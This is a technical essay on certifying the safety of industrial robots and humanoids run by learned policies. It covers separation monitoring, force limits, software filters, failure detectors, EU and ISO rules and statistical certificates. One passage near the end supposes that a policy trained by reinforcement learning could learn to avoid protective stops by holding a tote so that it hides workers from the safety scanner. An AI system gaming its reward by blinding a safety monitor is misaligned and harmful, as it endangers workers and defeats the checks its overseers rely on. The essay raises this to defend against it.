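Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with sensors that measure how close people are. The robot slows down as someone approaches and stops before they can touch it. The rules come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, which is now part of the robot safety standard ISO 10218. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give its formula for the protective separation distance:

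S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system doesn't measure a person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre.

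For a worked example, take the settings that Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used for a UR10e arm. It reacts in 0.15 s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², and a single allowance of 0.25 m covers the last three terms. An arm moving towards a person at 1 m/s needs 0.4 s to brake, so

S_p = 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.15 + 1²/(2 × 2.5) + 0.25 = 0.88 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 m

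The same formula gives a speed limit for any distance. When the person is 1 m away, the arm may approach at no more than 0.56 m/s, and at 0.49 m it must stand still. In the bad-swing example, the monitor would therefore slow the arm and then stop it, without any information about the policy.

The result depends heavily on how fast the robot can stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e moving at 5 m/s, before adding the sensor's errors. But this assumes the arm stops in 100 milliseconds and 50 mm. Braking at a constant rate from 5 m/s over those 100 milliseconds takes 250 mm, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m.

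The stopping distance for a robot running a learned policy should be based on the highest speed that a separate safety function allows. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) instead used the highest speed measured during the robot's normal movement. That is reasonable for a program that repeats the same path, but a learned policy may later move the robot faster than it did in any test.

### Power and force limiting

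Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people but limits the force of contact. Some robots are too light and slow to hurt anyone seriously. Others measure the torque in every joint and stop when they hit something. In the example, the arm would still hit the worker, but it would be moving slowly and would then stop.

The specification doesn't allow contact to go beyond the onset of pain, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. It lists force and pressure limits for 29 parts of the body, with separate values for a brief knock and for pinching against a fixed object. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit. They first calculate how much energy the body part can absorb, and then the speed at which the arm would deliver that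 much:

E_max = F_max² / 2k

v_max = √( 2 × E_max × (1/m_r + 1/m_h) )

F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Kim and colleagues' energy limits for the Neuromeka line were 0.49 joules for a hand and 0.11 joules for a face. If the arm has an effective mass of 10 kg, a hand 0.6 kg and a head 4.4 kg, the arm may hit a hand at up to 1.3 m/s but a face at only 0.27 m/s. If a table behind the hand keeps it from moving away, the hand has to absorb all the arm's energy, and the speed limit drops to 0.31 m/s. Even that figure ignores the force the motors keep applying until the arm stops. OSHA's manual calls for preventing all contact with the face, temples and throat.

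The limits are uncertain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, volunteers began to feel pain below the specification's values, but very few got even a minor bruise at the most pain they could bear. The limits therefore seem to allow some pain but leave a reasonable margin before serious injury, at least with the blunt shapes they were designed for.

A sharp or hot tool removes that safety margin. The specification doesn't allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, but the robot may have to carry a blade or a metal bracket. A soldering iron like Neuromeka's can burn a hand at any speed. A learned policy may also pick up a bracket by the wrong end and carry it with a corner pointing at the worker, which contact tests with the usual grip would not cover.

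Force limits chosen to protect people also do little to protect products. Bricher and Müller set their arm to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres. That corresponds to a force of 40 newtons half a metre from the joint, more than twice the 15-newton threshold in the peg-in-hole experiments described earlier.

### Software filters that correct the policy's commands

A safety filter is software between the policy and the motors. The policy proposes an action, and the filter sends the closest action that keeps the robot within a set of safe states. If the proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

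To do this, the filter needs a number h that measures the safety margin. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. In its simplest form, the control barrier function condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. A robot that starts in the safe set will stay there as long as its commands always meet this condition. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and brake harder.

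Suppose an arm is moving towards a clamp at 1 m/s, can brake at up to 2.5 m/s², and must stay at least 0.1 m away. A sensible margin is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

h = distance − speed²/(2 × 2.5) − 0.1

With γ = 2 per second, the condition limits the arm's acceleration to 2.5 × (2h/speed − 1). If the policy keeps asking the arm to speed up by 1 m/s², the filter responds as follows:

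| Distance to clamp | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command sent to the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 1.0 m | +2.5 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 0 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 m | −1.5 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² (brake) |
| 0.3 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² (brake fully) |

Each row assumes the arm is still moving at 1 m/s. In practice it would slow down earlier and never reach the last row at that speed.

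People are harder to avoid than clamps because they move. Parma and colleagues built the separation rule from ISO 10218 into a filter of this kind. Its margin is the closest the arm and the person would get if the arm started an emergency stop now, minus 0.25 m. The filter uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, whereas the standard monitor assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

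A simulation compared two versions of the filter with a standard monitor. In each test, the robot followed the same pick-and-place route for 15,000 seconds, with the same recorded human movements.

| Controller | Laps completed | Route points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard monitor | 41 | 100% |
| Filter that can leave the route freely | 994 | 63% |
| Filter that slows down and stays near the route | 789 | 93% |

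The gain in output is very large, but the evidence on safety is weaker. The physical arm sometimes kept moving towards the person after the predicted distance had fallen below the minimum, because the person had approached too quickly for it to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They suggest increasing the minimum distance, which would reduce output.

The paper's conclusion that its method "mathematically guarantees safety" is too strong, because the guarantee requires accurate measurements, an arm that can always brake as hard as the condition demands, and a calculation that finishes in time. The calculation missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second. The arm then repeated its previous command, which is probably harmless for a single cycle but would be dangerous if the calculation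 kept failing.

The experiment used a planned route, so it doesn't show how the filter would handle a policy that issues erratic commands. Filters based on distance also help little when the job requires contact, such as pushing in a connector. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveyed safety methods for robot manipulation and found weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact.

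### A shield tested with a learned policy

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) tested a related method, called a shield, on a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot controlled by a learned policy. The robot had to drive to a goal named in a written instruction without hitting anything.

The policy's large network interprets the instruction and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives distance readings from a laser sensor. The small network chooses whether to turn left, turn right or drive forward. Verification software can analyse the small network, but the large one is too big.

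Before the robot runs, the software searches for ranges of inputs in which the small network never chooses a forbidden action, such as driving forward when an obstacle is close. The result must hold for any numbers the large network might send, even if that network's interpretation of the instruction is completely wrong. For the physical robot, the software certified 77.1% of the possible inputs, allowing for errors in up to 0.5% of the certified region. The shield checks actions only in the remaining 22.9% and replaces any unsafe ones.

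In 18 physical episodes with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often, but 27.8% of episodes, or five in 18, ended in a collision. If the shield made no difference, the chance of all five collisions occurring without it would be about 2%, so the shield probably helped. But with only 18 shielded episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

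In simulation, the shield cut the share of runs with violations from 2.7% to zero for a version with a pretrained robot model as its large network, but the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. The shield replaced only 1.13% of the actions, so changing a few actions can evidently keep a policy from finishing its task. A filter on a factory arm could have the same effect.

A factory arm would also be harder to shield than the Stretch. The Stretch had three actions, and in the simulated version of the task its laser covered only the half-circle in front of it. An arm can hit something with its elbow while its gripper is clear. Corsi and colleagues note that their method covers only hazards that simple sensors can measure, so it could not, for example, prevent a robot from putting a glass too close to the edge of a table.

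### Detecting failures while the policy runs

Another kind of monitor checks for signs that the policy is failing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called Sentinel, first published in 2024, which combines two detectors.

One detector checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan. Many policies, including Humanoid's, plan in overlapping pieces. If the policy plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, the overlapping parts differ. The detector adds up these differences and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, set so that about 95% of known successful runs stay below it. The other detector sends video of the run to a general AI model (GPT-4o in the physical test) and asks whether the robot is making progress.

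In the physical task, pushing a chair into place, Sentinel detected all ten failed runs and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. These results are good, but the test was small. Ten detections out of ten are consistent with a miss rate as high as 26%. A false-alarm rate of one in ten would stop a line that runs 1,000 cycles a day about 100 times a day.

Detection with Sentinel took 9.6 seconds on average. That is fast enough to stop a robot that is stuck, but an arm moving at 1 m/s would hit a worker a metre away after one second. Sentinel is therefore better suited to limiting lost production than to preventing injuries.

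A policy can also be consistently wrong. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the plan detector caught only 44% of them, although the two detectors together caught 93%. Agia proves a limit on the plan detector's false alarms but does not guarantee that it will detect a failure, because that would require examples of failed runs as well as successful ones.

### Blocked sensors and lost output

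Separation monitoring fails if the sensor doesn't detect the person. A scanner may not detect a worker behind a pallet until they step out beside the arm. In 2012, researchers at the US standards institute NIST added a check for blocked views to a laser system that tracks people, as Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues describe in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*. The cautious response is to treat the hidden area as occupied, but then every passing cart may slow the robot.

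Neural networks can distinguish a person from a cart, which is one reason to use them as monitors, as on the Neuromeka line. Bricher and Müller tested four types of network with a depth camera while an arm tightened screws on an engine block. The best one shortened the work cycle by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner. But the networks had trouble with partly hidden arms, and the whole-body detector missed the person entirely in some poses. At a distance of 6 m, depth errors for some body parts exceeded half a metre, which is twice the whole allowance in the separation example above.

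A learned monitor must therefore be validated separately from the policy. This is easier than validating the policy because a plant can have people walk into an area without exposing them to a moving robot. As with harm-free trials, 299 independent test entries without a miss would put the miss rate below 1%, but only for the poses, clothing and lighting tested. Bricher and Müller used a single test subject and say their system is neither certified nor ready for deployment.

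Output lost to stops gives plants a reason to weaken any of these systems. In Parma and colleagues' simulation, the standard monitor allowed about one lap every six minutes, compared with one every 19 seconds for the filter that stayed near the route. A loss that large is a strong incentive to shorten the distances or switch the monitor off. In its manual, OSHA therefore tells inspectors to check that nobody has disabled or removed the safeguards.

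### Why cutting the power doesn't make a humanoid safe

Stopping a factory arm is relatively simple. A safety function can cut power to its motors, and its brakes then hold it still without software. A walking robot, however, has to stay powered and keep balancing to be safe, because if it loses power it falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was supposed to protect.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at Siemens in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 m cell, where it carried small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain covered the open side. If someone crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a radio signal to stop walking and stand still.

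Engineers can assess the light curtain, the safety controller and the radio link with established methods. In a conventional machine, the final step of a stop is a pair of monitored switches cutting the power, and engineers can also calculate how often those switches fail. The humanoid instead relies on its own balancing policy for this step, and no one has an accepted failure rate for that policy. A separate safety function is meant to keep the stop from depending on a control policy in this way.

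Stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall. If one foot is in the air when the stop signal arrives, the robot first has to put it down where it can keep its balance. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and put the worst total response time at about 1.1 seconds. If the radio link takes the full 192 milliseconds it is allowed, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 m in that time, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side, and the robot may be walking towards them.

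Ding and colleagues also interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a fall in up to 22% of such stops. They left full measurement of stopping distances to a later study, and they don't claim that the complete system meets any safety rating. For now, a plant can keep people safe from a humanoid by putting it behind a fence, which works whether the robot stays upright or falls.

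## What certification by confidence bound would require

Many conventional robot cells have the kind of safety rating that Ding and colleagues could not claim for their humanoid. The rating covers the functions that stop or limit the robot, but not the program that moves the arm through its task, whether a technician taught it or a neural network learned it. A certificate based on a confidence bound would add a number for how often the policy does something dangerous.

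### What engineers certify today

The process starts with a risk assessment. Engineers list the ways a robot cell could hurt someone, estimate the likelihood and severity of each injury, and then remove each hazard or add protection against it. They assess the whole application, including the tool, the parts and the layout as well as the arm.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the same arm may be safe with a foam block in its gripper and dangerous with a blade. It also replaces a list of six areas for robot manufacturers to consider with a single requirement to follow ISO 12100, the general risk assessment standard. The chapter on design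 has roughly tripled in length and now includes functions that limit stopping time and distance, as well as restart interlocks, which are directly relevant to the deaths after restarts described earlier.

ISO 10218 also sets a minimum reliability for safety functions, using scales from two other standards. ISO 13849-1 assigns a performance level from a to e, and IEC 62061 assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 3. Both levels depend on the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to protect anyone.

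| Performance level | Equivalent SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

The 2011 edition required level d, or SIL 2, for all robots. The 2025 edition keeps that requirement for most of them but accepts level b, or SIL 1, for small, slow ones. These "Class I" robots have an arm weighing no more than 10 kg, exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm per second.

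Engineers show that a safety function meets level d by calculating its failure rate from its parts, not by running it for a million hours. Ding and colleagues cite Siemens's calculation for an emergency stop, in which the button and its wiring contribute 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller 5.0, and the two switches that cut the power 1.45. The total is about 7.35 per billion hours, or one every 136 million hours. The inputs include wear data for the switches, the share of faults that the system detects by itself (at least 99%), and an allowance for faults that disable both switches at once. IEC 62061's method gives 12.4 per billion hours for the same stop, mainly because it gives the switches a failure rate five times as high. Both figures meet the highest level, but the result depends on the method as well as the hardware.

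This calculation doesn't fit a neural network, because a policy's mistakes come from what it learned and not from wear, which makes a switch fail after a roughly predictable number of cycles. For ordinary software, the standards regulate how programmers specify, write and check the code, but a trained network has no line-by-line specification to check against.

### Learned components in standards and law

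ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment guarded by conventional safety functions, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A learned insertion policy behind a light curtain is AI-controlled equipment with a conventional guard. The network that detects people on the Neuromeka line is AI inside a safety function, which is much harder to justify.

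The technical report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, would set requirements for the same uses. The German standards institute, DIN, lists it in an entry titled *Artificial intelligence* as a project that began in February 2025.

European law also separates safety functions from the rest of the machine. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a safety component as one that a company sells separately to fulfil a safety function, and whose failure endangers people. A policy that only inserts connectors has no safety function, so it is not a safety component.

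According to *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary from the European Parliament, stricter rules require a third party to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning in production clearly qualifies. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that a trained network can qualify even if it no longer learns, because its behaviour evolved during training. Intertek sells assessments and so gains from a broad reading. But on a narrow reading, a manufacturer could avoid third-party assessment by switching off learning before delivery.

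Some requirements of the European Union's Machinery Regulation still apply to the task policy. Errors in the logic of any control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and a self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Neither requirement specifies an error rate or confidence level. Manufacturers will probably meet them by physically or electronically limiting the arm's workspace, without any statistics about the policy.

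In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed how the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to machinery. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, describes the change as a late proposal that was contentious for a long time. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, says the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

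The European Union's 2026 amendment also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Under the amendment's explanatory text, an AI system intended solely for automation or better performance, as most task policies are, has no safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a failing policy could swing an arm into a worker or a clamp. It is unclear whether the explanatory text or the failure clause would determine if a robot policy is a safety component.

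The United States has no comparable requirement that a federal agency approve a policy before its first run. The employer decides, and may have to defend the decision to an inspector or a court afterwards. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules about machine guarding and cutting power during maintenance. Employers also have a general duty to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. A voluntary national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts the new ISO 10218.

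### The event, the tolerated rate and the conditions

None of these rules requires a confidence bound on a task policy. A plant that wanted one for its connector line might write:

> Policy version 14 issues a dangerous command at most 0.01 times an hour, with 95% confidence, when inserting cables from two named suppliers at up to 0.5 m/s with one operator at the table.

Each part of that sentence needs evidence, starting with the harmful event. A "dangerous command" could mean one that, without intervention, would press the arm against a person with more than the permitted force. The force limits for 29 parts of the body make this definition fairly precise. No similar limits exist for equipment, so the plant has to decide how much force on a socket counts as damaging. The plant also needs to know how many dangerous commands its detector misses.

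With a single threshold, a bruised hand and a fractured skull would each count as one event, even though the European Union's Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury. The plant could make a separate claim for each injury, with a lower permitted rate for the fracture.

Then someone has to choose the tolerated failure rate. Performance levels provide accepted rates for safety functions, but task policies have none. *CORE-RL*, by GS and colleagues, is the method that comes closest to a certificate of this kind. It leaves the choice to the customer, and its experiments use a failure rate of 5% per run. On a line with 1,000 cycles a day, that would allow 50 failures a day, which may be tolerable if a failure means a dropped cable but not if it means an injury. The accident records can't be used to set the rate, because they lack the hours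 of exposure needed to calculate what people already tolerate.

The operating conditions are easier to write down than to test. A risk assessment already has to state the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse. GS and colleagues also test a policy at several levels of sensor and motion error, but a level such as "5% sensor error" doesn't correspond to anything an operator can check. Someone would have to measure how much error a scratched lens or a worn gripper produces. Simulation alone isn't enough, since in the *ManiGuard* experiment simulated and real results disagreed most about safety violations when the scene was changed.

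### The version, the test data and the number of claims

The certificate has to apply to one fixed policy. GS and colleagues trained each policy once, from a single random starting point, and froze it before testing, so their results describe those particular networks. A second network from the same training program could behave differently and would need its own test.

Keeping the policy version fixed is technically simple. The plant can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and check before every shift that it has not changed. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 already includes checksums for safety-function settings. For a task policy, the checksum should also cover the camera calibration, the image processing and the low-level controller settings, because changing any of them can change how the robot moves. Keeping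 the version fixed is harder when the policy runs on a supplier's server. GS and colleagues designed their method for policies that a customer can only query, but a supplier could replace such a policy without telling the plant.

The test data must be independent of the training data. Physical trials that begin after the policy is frozen meet this condition at first. But if the plant sends a supplier videos of the failed trials and gets back an improved policy, those trials become training data, and a good result on the same crooked connectors proves little. The plant should keep some parts and layouts secret for the next test. Logged data is split into separate training and test sets for the same reason, but a buyer usually can't check whether the supplier did this.

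The bound also has to allow for the number of claims tested. GS and colleagues' 10% error rate covers only one grid of nine settings. They tested twelve policies under three kinds of disturbance, which makes 36 grids, each with its own 10% error rate. If every grid had the full 10% chance of error, three or four would be expected to contain a bound that is too low. This is acceptable in a research paper that reports every grid, but a supplier may show only the certificates that passed.

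The correction itself is cheap. If a plant wants m claims to hold together with probability 1 − δ, and each claim is that the harm rate per trial is below p, the number of clean trials it needs for each claim is

n = ln(m/δ) / −ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 1%, a plant needs 299 trials without a failure. To show this for 100 policies, with 95% confidence that all the claims are true, it needs 757 such trials of each. A plant that keeps retraining doesn't know in advance how many versions it will test, but it can allow the k-th version a 0.05/(k(k + 1)) chance of being wrongly certified. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many versions follow. The first version would then need 368 trials without a failure, and the twelfth would need 801. Outsiders don't know how many versions a supplier tested and rejected, because suppliers don't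 publish that number.

### Drift and re-approval

After approval, the plant has to notice if the policy becomes more dangerous, for instance because the parts have changed. It can't do this by counting injuries, because even if the injury rate rose from one per million hours to ten, the average wait for the first injury would still be 100,000 hours.

Dangerous commands are frequent enough to monitor. Suppose the certificate allows 0.01 per hour, and the plant withdraws the policy if four or more occur in a 100-hour period. A policy at the limit would average one per period, and the plant would have a 2% chance of withdrawing it by mistake. If the policy became ten times worse, it would average ten per period, and the plant would have a 99% chance of catching it. These figures assume that dangerous commands occur independently and that the logs record all of them.

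European rules will require some of the necessary records. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to record the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and manufacturers must be able to keep these data for a year. But the records exist only to show authorities that the machine complies, and they don't cover the task policy's ordinary commands. The Commission's forthcoming requirements must reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, according to the legal text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. These requirements would help with learned person detectors, but probably not with a policy that only does the task.

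Finally, certification would require a rule for re-approval, and the law requires much less than a statistical certificate would. The Machinery Regulation treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain additional protection necessary. Planned monthly retraining would usually not qualify, because the manufacturer would have foreseen it. Nor would retraining qualify if the existing separation monitor could handle the resulting risk, since no additional protection would be needed. The new policy could therefore go into production without a new legal assessment, even if it issued dangerous commands ten times as often as the old one.

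A certificate for the policy should lapse whenever the policy's checksum, the gripper, the camera or the cable supplier changes. The count of test hours then has to restart, even after a tiny update. Engineers will reasonably object to another 300 hours of testing, but there is not yet an accepted way to show that a retrained network has changed only a little in every situation that matters.

### Dividing the burden between the policy and a safety function

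A useful certificate for the policy doesn't have to reach one injury per million hours by itself. Suppose the connector policy runs for 300 hours without a dangerous command. The 95% upper bound on the rate is then about 0.01 per hour. Suppose also that the separation monitor fails to prevent contact once in every 10,000 dangerous commands. The bound on the rate of harm is

0.01 per hour × 1/10,000 = 0.000001 per hour

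or one harmful event per million hours. Trials alone would need 3 million hours to show the same rate. Ten robots could complete the 300 hours in little more than a day.

The plant can collect those hours by running the robot in a fenced cell and comparing its commands with recorded positions of workers from the old line, but this misses how people would react to the new robot.

The figure of one in 10,000 also needs evidence, which is easier to provide for hardware faults. A monitor with the highest fault rate allowed at performance level d develops one dangerous fault per million hours. If each fault stays hidden until the next dangerous command, an average of 100 hours later, the monitor is out of order for 100 hours in every million, or one in 10,000.

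If the policy issued dangerous commands ten times as often, the next one would reveal a broken monitor ten times sooner. Each fault would still lead to about one injury before someone repaired it. Hardware faults would therefore cause about one injury per million hours however often the policy issued dangerous commands, so the 300 hours of testing add almost no protection against these injuries.

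A working monitor can repeat the same failure indefinitely. If a pallet blocks a scanner's view of a worker's arm, the scanner will miss the arm every time, and injuries will rise in proportion to the number of dangerous commands. To show by testing that such misses happen in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, a plant would need about 30,000 staged approaches without a miss. The approaches would also have to resemble the situations in which the policy issues dangerous commands.

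Multiplying two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence in the product, because either bound could be wrong. To reach 95%, the plant could compute each bound at 97.5%, which takes 369 hours and about 37,000 approaches.

### How a policy can undermine the safety function

The multiplication is correct only if the second number is the chance that the monitor fails *when the policy issues a dangerous command*. The average chance of failure over ordinary working time may be far lower, for example if the robot sometimes carries a tote that blocks the scanner's view and its dangerous commands tend to come at those moments.

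| Dangerous commands with the view blocked | Chance that the monitor fails | Harmful events per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.01% | 101 |
| 1 in 10 | 10.01% | 1,001 |

If the scanner's view is blocked during one in every hundred dangerous commands, the robot is about a hundred times as dangerous as calculated from the simple product. The 300 hours of testing can't show how often the view would be blocked, because they included no dangerous commands.

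Blocked views and dangerous commands could easily occur together. A large tote may hide the worker from both the policy's camera and the scanner, so the policy moves the robot towards the worker and the monitor doesn't stop it. A policy could also wear out the safety hardware. Engineers rate power switches for a certain number of operations, and a policy that triggers ten times as many stops as they assumed will reach that number in a tenth of the time.

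If a protective stop ends an attempt and reduces the policy's reward, reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that leads to fewer stops. The policy could learn to keep away from people, but it could also learn to hold the tote where it hides them from the scanner, and the reward would not favour the safer behaviour. There are no reports of this from the deployments described earlier, but Humanoid's policies do learn to avoid stops, and a team would probably see a fall in stops as an improvement.

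Better sensor design can greatly reduce the problem. In experiments by Parma and colleagues, a radar sensor checked the operator's position independently of the main camera. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command", so a scanner with a blocked view should stop the robot. The plant can also replay the policy's recorded arm positions at low speed, with its largest parts in the gripper, while someone moves a dummy around the table. If the scanner loses track of the dummy, engineers can identify the fault before it hurts anyone.

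The plant has to repeat that replay after retraining, since the robot may carry the tote differently under a new policy. The evidence for a sensor depends partly on how the robot moves, unlike the evidence for a fence.

### Whether the policy needs a certificate at all

Current rules largely support certifying only the safety functions, and the case for doing so is strong for a conventional arm. A monitor at performance level d already limits injuries from its own hardware faults to about one per million hours, however bad the policy is. Retraining the policy leaves the monitor's rating valid but means the policy's 300 hours no longer count as evidence. Certifying the policy might even do harm if managers used the certificate to justify shortening the separation distance.

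The argument is weaker for hazards that the safety functions don't detect. For example, a separation monitor doesn't detect a bracket held with its sharp corner outwards, or a part about to slip from the gripper. In these cases the policy's behaviour provides most of the protection, and the only available evidence is about the policy.

Certification is harder for general-purpose robots. Under ISO 10218, engineers assess an application, which is workable for a connector cell because it does one job for months. A robot that follows spoken or written instructions may carry boxes in the morning and open them with a knife in the afternoon. Either someone assesses every new task, which removes much of the reason for buying such a robot, or the evidence has to cover the policy across many tasks. Kube and colleagues found little sign that the models are ready for that. They assessed 324 pretrained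 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, and even the best models met only a fraction of them. An AI model made most of these judgements from the published literature, so a low score may partly reflect poor documentation, though a certifier would need good documentation too.

Humanoids are the clearest case for examining a policy's internals, because their protective stop depends on a policy. Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely, but say that its probabilities aren't a certifiable failure rate. They don't propose a confidence bound, which would be hard to use because matching performance level d through trials alone would take 3 million hours without a fall, and matching the two switches that the policy replaces would take about 2 billion hours.

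For a fenced arm, certifying only the safety functions is therefore the better rule for preventing injuries. For an arm that shares space with people, a modest bound on dangerous commands is practical and covers risks that a hardware rating misses. A humanoid's balancing policy is part of its safety function and should meet the same standard as the switches it replaces.

Safety functions do little to prevent damage or lost production. GS and colleagues present their method as an acceptance test for a customer deciding whether to take a policy from a supplier. A plant could use it that way without waiting for a regulator. The purchase contract would specify the parts, the permitted rate of crushed connectors and the number of trials, and the supplier would pay for the connectors.
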